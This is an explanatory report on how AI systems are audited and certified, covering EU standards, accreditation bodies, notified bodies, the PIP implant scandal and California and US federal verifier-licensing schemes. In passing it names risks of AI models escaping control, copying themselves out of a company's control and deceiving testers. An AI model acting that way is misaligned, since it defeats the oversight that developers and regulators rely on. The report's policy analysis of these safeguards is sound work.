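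In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public cannot see whom the experts work for. The Commission replied that the work needs industry's expertise, and pointed to a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Outsiders cannot check either side's claim, because the Commission holds no official figures and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

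Consumer, environmental, trade union and small-business groups receive EU money to take part in standard-setting, which has given them some influence. The small-business group leads the working group for EN 18286, and CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that experts from ANEC, a consumer body, contributed to the text from the beginning. But the Commission acknowledges that these groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process, which large companies can manage more easily.

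The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in a decision dated 25 November (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews standards meaningfully before approving them, but suggested ways to make the standard-setters more open.

The review is a real safeguard, and seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. But its reach is limited because the Commission says it cannot interfere with technical content that satisfies the law. Under the Commission's checklist, requirements must also be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the more precisely the committee writes a standard on bias, the more of the political question it decides. Legislators could set the acceptable gap themselves and leave the committee to decide how to measure it. The Act also allows the Commission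 to write its own "common specifications" if the standards are deficient, though it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage.

### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The standards now in preparation are for high-risk systems. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It relies instead on a code of practice that independent experts drafted between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from more than 1,000 participants. The code was finished faster than EN 18286, which took more than three years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

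The safety chapter covers the most capable models. Signatories must write a safety framework, assess risks such as help with biological weapons, and report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test a model, as well as testing it themselves. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. It can also skip them if it searches properly, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and finds no qualified evaluator. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

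These exceptions give the developer considerable discretion, since it first judges whether two models are similar and whether an evaluator is qualified. The code also carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. Signatories can use it to show compliance, but the omnibus confirms that it grants no presumption of conformity.

### Auditing a developer against its own framework

Both the code and the draft Great American AI Act require developers to write their own safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 of 2025 requires large developers to publish one and follow it. An auditor could use the framework as the standard. The text already exists, it fits the company's own systems, and the company can revise it within weeks of discovering a new risk. It may contain promises that an auditor can check, such as Larkfield's rule that two employees must approve any copy of the weights.

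The drawback of auditing developers against their own frameworks is that they can change them. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, Anthropic amended its framework so that its required protection against theft of model weights no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. There may have been good reasons for the change, since few companies can stop a determined employee with the right access, but the same security could fail an audit under the old wording and pass under the new. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

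The draft Act also has the auditor judge the framework itself. This again requires an outside standard, because otherwise the verdict depends on the auditor's opinion. A simpler precaution would be to audit the company against the version in force at the start of the period and report every change that weakened it. This would stop a company from quietly weakening its framework shortly before the audit, though it would not make a poor framework adequate.

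### Boards that write standards for auditors

Auditors also need standards for their own work, such as how many access logs to sample and when the evidence is too thin to support a conclusion. David Manheim and colleagues argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that simply publishing more auditing standards could do harm, because inconsistent standards would multiply and companies would ignore them. They propose a permanent board that would develop and update audit methods, drawing on practice in accounting, aviation and nuclear power. Audits would cover the whole development process as well as the finished system.

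The concern about competing standards is justified. A company that can choose among several schemes has a reason to choose the easiest, and customers may not notice the difference. A board would fix this only if a law or regulator made its standards compulsory. A permanent board may also be slow. The PCAOB adopted the accounting profession's existing standards as a temporary measure in 2003 and was still replacing some of them in 2024. An AI board could also start from existing texts, but it would have to revise them far faster.

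California considered giving a public body part of this role. Until legislators amended it on 24 August, SB 813 included the commission and directed the state to develop minimum and advanced safety standards for AI. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the removal of both provisions but still opposed the bill. The group wants governments to support international standards, which would spare its members a different set of rules in each state. However, the EU's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that an international standard does not guarantee uniform rules.

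The alliance's objection about lawsuits is stronger. Under the August text, if someone sued over harm from an AI system, an audit's compliance with a standard "identified" under the law would be relevant to the case. But the bill did not state who would identify a standard or how. The EU avoids this problem by attaching legal effect only to standards cited in the Official Journal, where anyone can look them up.

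### Underwriters Laboratories

Private standards can also take hold without legislation if whoever pays for failures insists on them. In 1893 William Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected wiring at the Chicago World's Fair, where insurers feared that the new electric lighting would cause fires. The next year he opened a small testing laboratory with insurers' money. It became Underwriters Laboratories in 1901 and published its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903. Its inspectors later began visiting factories to check that labelled goods still met the requirements. Public authorities came to rely on this kind of testing, and US workplace rules now require approved laboratories to certify many kinds of electrical equipment.

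The arrangement worked partly because the laboratory's backers lost money when a dangerous product passed. Fires were also common enough for insurers to learn which products caused them, and a laboratory could put a door in a furnace and time how long it held.

Insurers have no comparable record of catastrophes caused by frontier AI, and the largest losses could exceed what any of them could pay. Some have therefore sought to exclude AI from their policies instead of setting conditions for cover. Merrill's approach fits everyday failures better, such as a customer-service agent that leaks personal data. In 2025 AIUC, a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, launched AIUC-1, a standard that combines requirements for companies with regular technical tests. Within a few years, insurers could learn from claims for leaked data whether agents that pass those tests cause fewer losses, but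 they would learn little from those claims about whether Larkfield's model could help someone build a weapon.

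## Accrediting certifiers: the international system and EU notified bodies

Almost anyone can start a firm and sell certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, because ISO publishes standards but does not approve the firms that audit against them. A customer deciding how far to trust a certificate can check whether an accreditor has examined the certifier that issued it. Accreditors from other countries examine that accreditor. In the European Union, a certifier that wants to assess high-risk systems under the AI Act also needs a member state to designate it as a notified body.

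| Organisation under examination | Examiner | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Company that builds or uses AI | Certifier | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Certifier of management systems | National accreditor | ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus ISO/IEC 42006 for AI |
| Certifier of products | National accreditor | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| National accreditor | Accreditors from other countries | ISO/IEC 17011 |

### One certifier's path to accreditation

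Suppose Aldermoor, an invented British firm, wants to certify AI management systems. It applies to the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the country's only national accreditor. Under UKAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2021), Aldermoor submits its procedures and technical documents, signs an agreement and pays a fee. UKAS estimates how many days the work will take and names its assessors. Aldermoor has ten working days to object to an assessor, for example one with ties to a rival, but UKAS can reject an objection it considers unreasonable.

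The assessors begin with Aldermoor's documents, including its rules on conflicts of interest and the qualifications it expects of auditors. They then visit its office, interview staff and read its records. The most revealing step is the witnessed audit, in which a UKAS assessor goes with Aldermoor's auditors to Larkfield and watches them work. Suppose a Larkfield manager tells an auditor that the company reviews its AI risks every quarter, and the auditor writes this down without asking for the minutes. The assessor would record a finding against Aldermoor, even if Larkfield does hold the reviews.

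Aldermoor has up to three months to correct any breach, explain its cause and send evidence. The assessors can discuss the remedy but cannot design it, because they would then have to judge their own advice. A UKAS employee who took no part in the assessment makes the final decision. If UKAS grants accreditation, it publishes a schedule of what the accreditation covers, so customers can see whether it includes AI or only, say, information security.

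UKAS returns after six months and then every year, with a full reassessment every fourth year. It can also visit unannounced if a complaint or a whistle-blower raises serious concerns. Suppose UKAS discovers in the second year that Aldermoor has been sending auditors who know nothing about AI. After giving the firm a chance to comment, it could suspend all of Aldermoor's accreditation or only the part that covers AI. A suspension normally lasts no more than three months, and UKAS can withdraw the accreditation permanently if Aldermoor fails to fix the problem. If Aldermoor had lied about its auditors' experience, UKAS would begin withdrawing the accreditation straight away.

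These checks have limits. Aldermoor usually knows when the assessors are coming, and its auditors can see them watching. UKAS also examines only a sample of the work and warns certifiers that it may have missed faults. Accreditation is therefore good evidence that Aldermoor can carry out a competent audit, but weaker evidence that it did so at Larkfield when no UKAS assessor was present.

### What the ISO standards require

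ISO/IEC 17011 is the standard for accreditors. According to its introduction, accreditors must be independent of the certifiers they assess and of those certifiers' clients, and they normally do not distribute profits (ISO, 2017). An accreditor also cannot sell the certificates or advice that its certifiers sell, because it would then compete with the firms it assesses.

Certifiers of management systems have to meet ISO/IEC 17021-1. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form India's national accreditor uses to check certifiers' paperwork, reproduces the clauses of that standard and of ISO/IEC 42006. Certifiers may not sell consultancy on management systems, and an auditor who has advised a client should wait at least two years before auditing it. The first audit has two stages. Auditors first study how the company has designed its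 system, then check whether people follow it. Someone other than the auditors then decides whether to issue the certificate. Before that decision, the company must have corrected any major fault, but it needs only a plan for correcting minor ones.

ISO/IEC 17065 covers certifiers of products, processes and services. These certifiers evaluate the product itself, often by testing it, and then decide whether it meets the requirements. A certificate under ISO/IEC 17065 could cover a model that Larkfield sells, whereas one under ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers only how Larkfield manages its work.

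ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 to add rules for certifying AI management systems. ISO (2025) describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1 that can also form part of schemes for certifying AI products. The form from NABCB shows how much it adds:

- **Experience.** Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing other management systems.
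- **Conflicts of interest.** The ban on consultancy extends to advice on AI management, information security, data protection and risk management. Certifiers also may not outsource the audits.
- **Access.** The certifier must ask in advance whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If it cannot audit properly without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client arranges access.
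- **Insurance.** The certifier's cover must be in proportion to its clients' turnover.
- **Labelling.** The certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products as certified.

The rule on access is the most useful of these for frontier AI, because a certifier cannot issue the certificate if it is denied the access it needs. But the certifier decides how much access is enough, and its client could switch to another certifier. The experience rule is easy to meet. A year's work on a shop's recommendation system would count, although it would teach an auditor little about how Larkfield trains a frontier model. The rules also don't require auditors to know how to test whether a model can plan a cyberattack.

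Anthropic received its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate six months before ISO published the requirements for firms that certify against that standard. Schellman, the firm that Desai heads, issued the certificate and was already accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American accreditor. ANAB had to judge Schellman against the general standard for certifiers and ANAB's own view of what AI audits required.

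### How one country accepts another's certificates

Each EU member state may have only one national accreditor, and EU law bars these bodies from competing with one another. Britain has kept a similar arrangement. Its accreditor, UKAS, is a self-funding non-profit, and the business department sets its annual priorities, according to the official guidance *Conformity assessment and accreditation* (2025). In the United States, ANAB is a private non-profit that competes with other accreditors. Competition can speed up service and lower fees, but it also lets a certifier look for the least demanding accreditor. A British certifier has less opportunity to do that, though it can still seek accreditation abroad.

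International agreements are supposed to make the choice of accreditor matter less. An accreditor that wants to join lets a team from other countries' accreditors inspect its files and watch its assessors at work. ANSI's *Overview of ISO/IEC 17011* says that the standard provides the requirements for these peer evaluations. If the team's report satisfies the other members, they agree to treat the newcomer's accreditations as equivalent to their own. A customer in Japan can then rely on a certificate that Aldermoor issued under UKAS accreditation, and Larkfield does not need a separate audit for each market. The main agreement on certification developed under the International Accreditation Forum, an association of accreditors.

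The evaluators know the work well, but colleagues from other accreditors will soon be evaluating them, which gives them some reason to be lenient. Expelling a member would also cast doubt on every certificate issued under its name. The agreements also bind accreditors rather than governments. After Brexit, Britain's notified bodies lost their status under EU law, although UKAS stayed in the international system.

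AI certification is already international. In September 2025 UKAS was observing certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven of them, including Schellman, were close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and another 12 had applications in progress. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reports that BSI, which is also Britain's national standards body, was the first to receive UKAS accreditation for the standard and already held accreditation from the Dutch accreditor. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* reports that the pilot has ended and that applications remain open.

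### Notified bodies under the AI Act

Only a notified body can carry out the outside assessments that the AI Act requires, so accreditation alone is not enough. To become one, a certifier applies to the notifying authority of the member state where it is based. It lists the kinds of AI system it wants to assess and shows that it is competent, insured and independent of the companies that make them. An accreditation certificate is the usual evidence, though the Act allows other documents.

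If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states. This tells them that the authority has verified and designated the body, according to *Notification*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Commission and member states have two weeks to object if the body has an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other evidence. If nobody objects, the body can start work anywhere in the EU. The national authority must keep monitoring it and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation.

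What a certifier must prove also depends on the assessment it wants to offer. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the requirements for the assessing body differ between the Act's procedures. For a biometric system, for example, a notified body examines both the company's quality management and the system's technical documentation, so it needs the skills of a management auditor and a product certifier. It can ask for the training data and, if every other reasonable check has failed, for access to the trained model.

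Most high-risk AI systems never reach a notified body, as the table shows.

| Type of AI | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed high-risk uses | The company itself |
| Biometric systems that follow harmonised standards in full | The company or a notified body, as the company chooses |
| Biometric systems for which standards are missing, or which follow them only in part | A notified body |
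| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, if they need outside assessment | The market surveillance authority, which replaces the notified body |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices | The notified body for that product |
| General-purpose models | No notified body; the Commission's AI Office supervises their developers |

Larkfield could therefore sell its frontier model in Europe without dealing with a notified body. It could also assess its own tool for ranking job applicants, even though a biased version might deny thousands of people a job. According to the Act's preamble, legislators kept outside assessment narrow, at least at first, because certifiers had more experience with product safety than with AI. Legislators doubted that there would be enough competent people to assess more systems.

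It is unclear how many notified bodies had been designated under the Act by late 2026. The European Commission's *Article 35* explains that the Commission gives each one a number and keeps a public list, but the page gives no total. According to the European Parliament, the rules on designation have applied since August 2025, so states have had more than a year to begin. Demand for notified bodies will depend partly on the delayed technical standards. If the standards for biometric systems are still missing when the rules take effect in December 2027, makers of these systems will no longer be able to assess their own products, and all of them will need a notified body or, for police and border systems, a public authority to do it.

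### The PIP breast implants

The EU has relied on notified bodies for medical devices since the 1990s, and their worst failure involved a French maker of breast implants, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). The law required a notified body to approve the implants' design and the company's quality system. In 1997 PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company designated as a notified body. PIP then filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in the approved design. By the time French inspectors exposed the fraud in March 2010, surgeons had given PIP implants to roughly 300,000 women worldwide.

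TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. Before the auditors arrived, PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and the documents that mentioned it. The auditors never had an implant tested or inspected the company's business records, which could have shown that it was buying too little medical-grade gel for the number of implants it sold. In 2013 a French criminal court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud and recognised TÜV Rheinland as one of his victims.

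Patients argued that TÜV Rheinland should have caught him. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued the company for €40,000, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law had required. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left compensation largely to national law, and Schmitt lost her case that year. But in 2020 the Federal Court of Justice accepted in a health insurer's case that a notified body could be liable to patients, and sent that case back to a lower court.

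French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021, more than a decade after the scandal broke, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

TÜV Rheinland's designation was valid, and the company knew how to audit a factory, but the law let it announce its inspections in advance and rely on the records that PIP chose to show. An AI developer could exploit the same weakness more easily. If Larkfield knew that Aldermoor was coming on Monday, it could disconnect the machines holding the unguarded copy of its weights the Friday before and reconnect them a week later.

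### Reforms, and the queue that followed

The scandal also drew attention to the authorities that designated notified bodies. A certificate from any notified body was valid across the EU, so a manufacturer could choose the least demanding one, and each state had some reason to be lenient with its own certifiers. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a dangerously flawed artificial hip and found notified bodies willing to approve it.

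The EU responded in 2013 by making joint assessments compulsory. In these, experts from the Commission and other member states help the national authority examine a notified body. The Commission also recommended unannounced audits of manufacturers at least once every three years. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 kept the joint assessments and made unannounced audits compulsory, but only once every five years. Auditors must also test samples of the devices or check how the company makes them. Every notified body had to apply for designation again under these rules.

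The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from around 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by the end of the decade. Some failed the new assessments or gave up part of their work, and others left because the business no longer seemed worthwhile. LRQA, a large British certifier, announced its withdrawal in 2019. When the regulation took effect in May 2021, only about 20 bodies had the new designation. Brexit also contributed to the fall by removing British bodies from the EU system.

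The remaining bodies soon had more work than they could handle. The regulation required more clinical evidence and outside assessment of more products, while more than 20,000 certificates issued under the old law were due to expire by May 2024. According to the Commission, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications by October 2022, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Many applications were incomplete, which slowed the work further. Heart specialists warned that some devices for children might disappear from the market because their makers would not pay to recertify them.

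In March 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to meet the new requirements if they applied for certification in time and met other conditions. Thousands of older devices therefore stayed on sale without fully meeting those requirements. The number of notified bodies has since recovered to around 50. In December 2025 the Commission proposed easing the regulation, partly by ending the five-year limit on certificates.

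### Strict accreditation and enough auditors

Much of the bottleneck in device certification came from making every certifier reapply while manufacturers also needed new certificates, so the device record is weaker evidence against strict accreditation in general than is often claimed. PIP exploited weaknesses in how auditors worked, and regulators could have required surprise visits and checks of purchase records without making anyone reapply. PIP's certifier, TÜV Rheinland, passed the tougher designation process in 2019. Tighter audit rules also take up auditors' time and can lengthen a queue, but they do not stop certifiers from working while their applications are reviewed.

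The AI Act does not copy the main reforms. Other states can object to a designation, but the Act does not require joint assessments. Notified bodies must periodically audit the makers of biometric systems, but none of those audits has to be unannounced. AI in medical devices is better covered because the device rules still apply to it.

The EU may still face a shortage of notified bodies. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in October 2025 that having too few organisations able to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the AI Act. Its members would gain from an easier designation process, but their experience after 2021 makes the warning credible. EU legislators have begun to plan for shortages in other sectors. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, member states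 must try to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026 to prevent product delays, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IV*. The law's main obligations begin a year later.

Accreditors can also admit certifiers in stages. UKAS can approve a firm for part of the work it applied for and add the rest once the firm has corrected its faults. Until the end of 2027, ISO/IEC 42006 lets audit team leaders qualify with experience of three information security audits instead of three AI audits, because few people had led any AI audits when the standard appeared. This allows certification to start, but some early certificates will come from teams whose leaders are still learning to audit AI.

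Frontier AI has a different supply problem. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a few good auditors could cover them all, and a queue of thousands is unlikely. But an accreditor needs spare auditors before it can credibly threaten to remove a bad one. If only three firms could audit Larkfield, and two of them had recently advised it, an accreditor would find it very hard to suspend the third, because Larkfield would have nobody left to hire and, through no fault of its own, would breach any law that required a yearly audit.

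Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier auditors with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialist skills. An established security firm could then qualify to check how Larkfield protects its model weights without showing that it can also test a model for deception. This would bring in auditors sooner, but customers would need to be able to see which endorsements a firm held. Otherwise Larkfield could hire the security firm, pass an audit that covered only security and advertise that it has an accredited safety auditor.

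## Licensing private organisations to verify AI

A government that cannot test frontier models itself can license private firms to do it. It can also require developers to hire a licensed firm, and it can bar firms that do bad work. California passed a law in September 2026 to select private verifiers, and a bill in Congress would license them nationally. Both resemble an older academic proposal for a market in regulation.

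### A market in regulation

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed licensing private regulators for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and developed the proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that legislators lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves are not accountable to voters. Under their scheme, a government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum crash rate for delivery drones, and licenses private regulators whose methods can achieve it. Every company in the industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one.

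Suppose a government decides that frontier models must refuse nearly all requests for help with cyberattacks. It licenses Aldermoor, the invented certifier from the previous section, and two rivals. Aldermoor builds software that tries a million versions of such requests overnight, while its rivals still pay people to type them. Aldermoor can charge Larkfield less and find more faults, so its rivals must improve their methods or lose clients. A government agency would need a budget and new staff to do the same, and no competitor would push it to try.

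But Larkfield may also prefer a regulator that finds fewer faults. If one of Aldermoor's rivals runs a short test and approves nearly everything, Larkfield saves the cost of repairs as well as part of the fee. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking whether each regulator's clients achieve the required result and revoking the regulator's licence if they don't. These checks work for drone crashes, which are common enough to count. But if the failure is a rare disaster, a lenient regulator could stay in business for years before anyone noticed.

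Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han tested the incentives in *Both Eyes Open* (2023), using a mathematical model in which companies and regulators gradually adopt whatever behaviour benefits them most. They found that a bounty for catching unsafe companies can backfire, because companies adjust their behaviour to how hard regulators are looking, which leaves regulators little reason to invest in better tests. The researchers recommend that governments pay regulators by default and withhold the money from any that miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. A regulatory market therefore reduces the expertise a government needs, but the government still needs enough to find out what regulators missed.

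### How California's scheme became voluntary

SB 813, a bill by California state senator Jerry McNerney, began as something close to a regulatory market but lost most of its force before it became law. The table is based on the digests of the bill's successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

| Version | Who would choose the verifiers | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Original scheme | Attorney General | Verifiers certify AI models and applications; certified developers gain an advantage in injury lawsuits |
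| First commission version | A new AI Standards and Safety Commission | Verifiers carry out the risk plan in their application and report every year |
| Second commission version | The same commission, or an e-safety commission from another bill | Commission also writes standards for AI auditors |
| Law of 9 September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Agency writes criteria for verifiers; no developer has to hire one |

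The original bill called the verifiers "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". To receive a renewable three-year designation, an organisation would have needed a plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that copy themselves out of a company's control. It would then have certified models that met its requirements and withdrawn certification from those that stopped meeting them. Hadfield and Clark proposed requiring companies to buy this service. The bill instead offered legal protection to companies that bought it, but legislators later dropped that protection.

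The final version leaves out certification as well as the reward. The text of the law, which the legislative tracker GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write application rules and criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs). When it writes the criteria, the agency must at least consider whether an organisation:

- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable measures and methods for doing so
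- has staff or contractors with enough technical expertise
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- is free from the control of the company it assesses and does not depend on it for operations or management.

Applicants must also name the benchmarks and methods they intend to use. The agency decides how demanding each criterion will be, so the rules it writes before the 2028 deadline will largely determine whether designation is meaningful. Its advisory working groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in people who know the models, but the engineers will help decide who may examine their employers.

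The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation for failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentation, conflicts of interest that impair independence, poor documentation or lapses in cybersecurity. The procedures must also cover any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on a verifier's integrity, objectivity or competence. If Aldermoor left Larkfield's files on an unprotected server, the agency could act even if the audit had been excellent. But the law does not require the agency to repeat any of a verifier's work, so the agency may learn of a careless audit only from a complaint or a news report.

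Each verifier will send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any relevant changes to its funding or governance. It can redact trade secrets and security details if it explains what kind of information it has removed.

Under the law, no company has to hire a verifier to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework "voluntary" and describes it as the first of its kind in the nation. Being voluntary may help explain why the bill passed easily, with the state senate approving the final text by 37 votes to none.

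Without a requirement to use California's verifiers, demand for them has to come from elsewhere. Some may come from Illinois, where an audit requirement for large frontier developers begins in January 2028, the same month as California's deadline. Illinois does not license auditors, so a developer that needs an audit there could choose a firm that California has designated. A bank or an insurer could also ask a developer to use one. If few of them do, California's approved verifiers will have little work.

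### The auditor registry

California passed a second law on the same day. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether Larkfield follows the safety framework that California already requires it to publish would probably qualify.

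Registration sets a minimum for all auditors, whereas designation as an IVO under SB 813 is an optional mark of expertise. A registered auditor pays a fee, gives the agency information about itself and displays its registration number in its advertisements. The public can report misconduct through the registry's website. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General. Aldermoor could therefore register without becoming an IVO, or become an IVO in 2028, a year before the ban on unregistered auditors starts.

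Legislators weakened the registry's independence rules as the bill progressed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. It also bars them from any audit in which a financial, business or employment interest could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An Aldermoor auditor could apply to Larkfield the day after the audit ended, provided no such interest existed during it.

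Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the registry's reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, because the California Board of Accountancy already regulates them. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the board investigates and reports back. This avoids subjecting firms to two sets of rules, but it leaves a board whose expertise is accounting to judge misconduct in AI audits.

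### Who wanted the California law

Fathom, a non-profit that promoted SB 813, is the main advocate of licensed verifiers. It made its case most fully in July, when it welcomed a federal bill and argued that competing organisations can keep improving their methods while the government holds them to one public standard and revokes the licences of those whose work fails. This is Hadfield and Clark's argument, and it fits the federal bill much better than the law California passed. SB 813 sets no safety standard for AI developers, so the state has no common measure for comparing verifiers' results.

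The Business Software Alliance still opposed SB 813 after legislators removed the commission. Its worry about how courts would use the audits has some basis, because the final text still makes an audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit, though it now adds that failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce opposed a tougher bill, SB 1047, arguing that developers would face high costs and could be sued for failing to foresee every harmful use of their models. That objection has little force against SB 813 as passed, because developers do not have to take part in the scheme.

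Virginia was more cautious, enacting a law that requires a study of how to license verifiers but does not create a licence. Its officials will be able to see California's criteria before recommending any of their own.

### Section 112 of the Great American AI Act

The federal draft is much closer to a regulatory market, because large developers would have to hire a licensed verifier. Section 112 of the discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), gives the licensing power to the director of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. A law firm summary, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), says the same. Some accounts wrongly call the verifiers state-licensed, but states are involved only later, when their attorneys general can choose to receive audit reports and take developers to court.

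In the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the sponsors defend the use of private firms as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". A private firm can hire faster and pay more, but whether it also tests more rigorously depends on what it must do to win and keep its licence.

To apply, Aldermoor would submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods, how it would confirm that a developer had corrected a fault, and how it would keep up with new technology. The director could license Aldermoor only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Expert panels could advise on the decision. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget, for three years, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CAISI could also charge verifiers and large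 developers fees.

The director would judge the plan by whether it ensured "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property. The harm must come from a model that helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Mitigation is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains.

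This gives verifiers a government-set outcome, as Hadfield and Clark wanted, but the outcome is very hard to measure. Aldermoor might have to weigh the medicines that Larkfield's model could help discover against a small chance that it helps someone start a pandemic. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions, and a developer that predicts enormous benefits could justify a considerable risk. Larkfield would have a strong incentive to hire the more optimistic verifier. A narrower test, such as how often a model gives useful help with specified steps in making a weapon, would leave less room for such differences in judgment.

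Audits would begin within a year of the law's passage and continue every six months for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Section 112 would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, leaving time for only four or five rounds. Larkfield would have to give Aldermoor prompt access to its staff, systems and unredacted records.

In its report, Aldermoor would judge Larkfield's precautions separately for each kind of catastrophic risk and recommend corrections. Its lead partner would sign the report, certifying that it was accurate and that the firm had no conflict of interest. Within 30 days of the audit, Larkfield would send CAISI its own account of the findings and its response, with Aldermoor's signed opinion on whether the response was adequate. This would partly address the problem Casper and colleagues identified, that developers often give no adequate public answer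 to serious findings.

Verifiers would also have duties between audits. Suppose Aldermoor approves Larkfield's model in January, and an update in March lets the model plan attacks that the January tests had ruled out. Once Aldermoor concludes that its earlier finding no longer holds, it would have seven days to tell CAISI, and Larkfield would then have seven days to respond. If Larkfield's failure to comply with section 112 posed an imminent catastrophic risk, Aldermoor would have to refer the matter to the US attorney general within seven days, which is a long time for an imminent risk.

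The draft exempts the reports from freedom of information requests, and CAISI would publish only periodic summaries of the combined findings.

### The verifiers' liability shield

Section 112 would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had audited. The only exception would be for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require, and could not demand documents from the verifier before it had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. A verifier that had followed the law and CAISI's rules could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

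This shield is modelled on one Congress wrote to protect makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The drafters followed the original so closely that one clause of the U.S. House text still refers to a "covered countermeasure administered to" the injured person.

Suppose Aldermoor approves Larkfield's model, which then carries out a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of equipment but injures nobody. The equipment's owners could not sue Aldermoor even if it had deliberately falsified its report, because the exception does not cover property damage. By contrast, French courts eventually held TÜV Rheinland negligent over the PIP breast implants, and the risk of such rulings gives European certifiers a financial reason to be careful.

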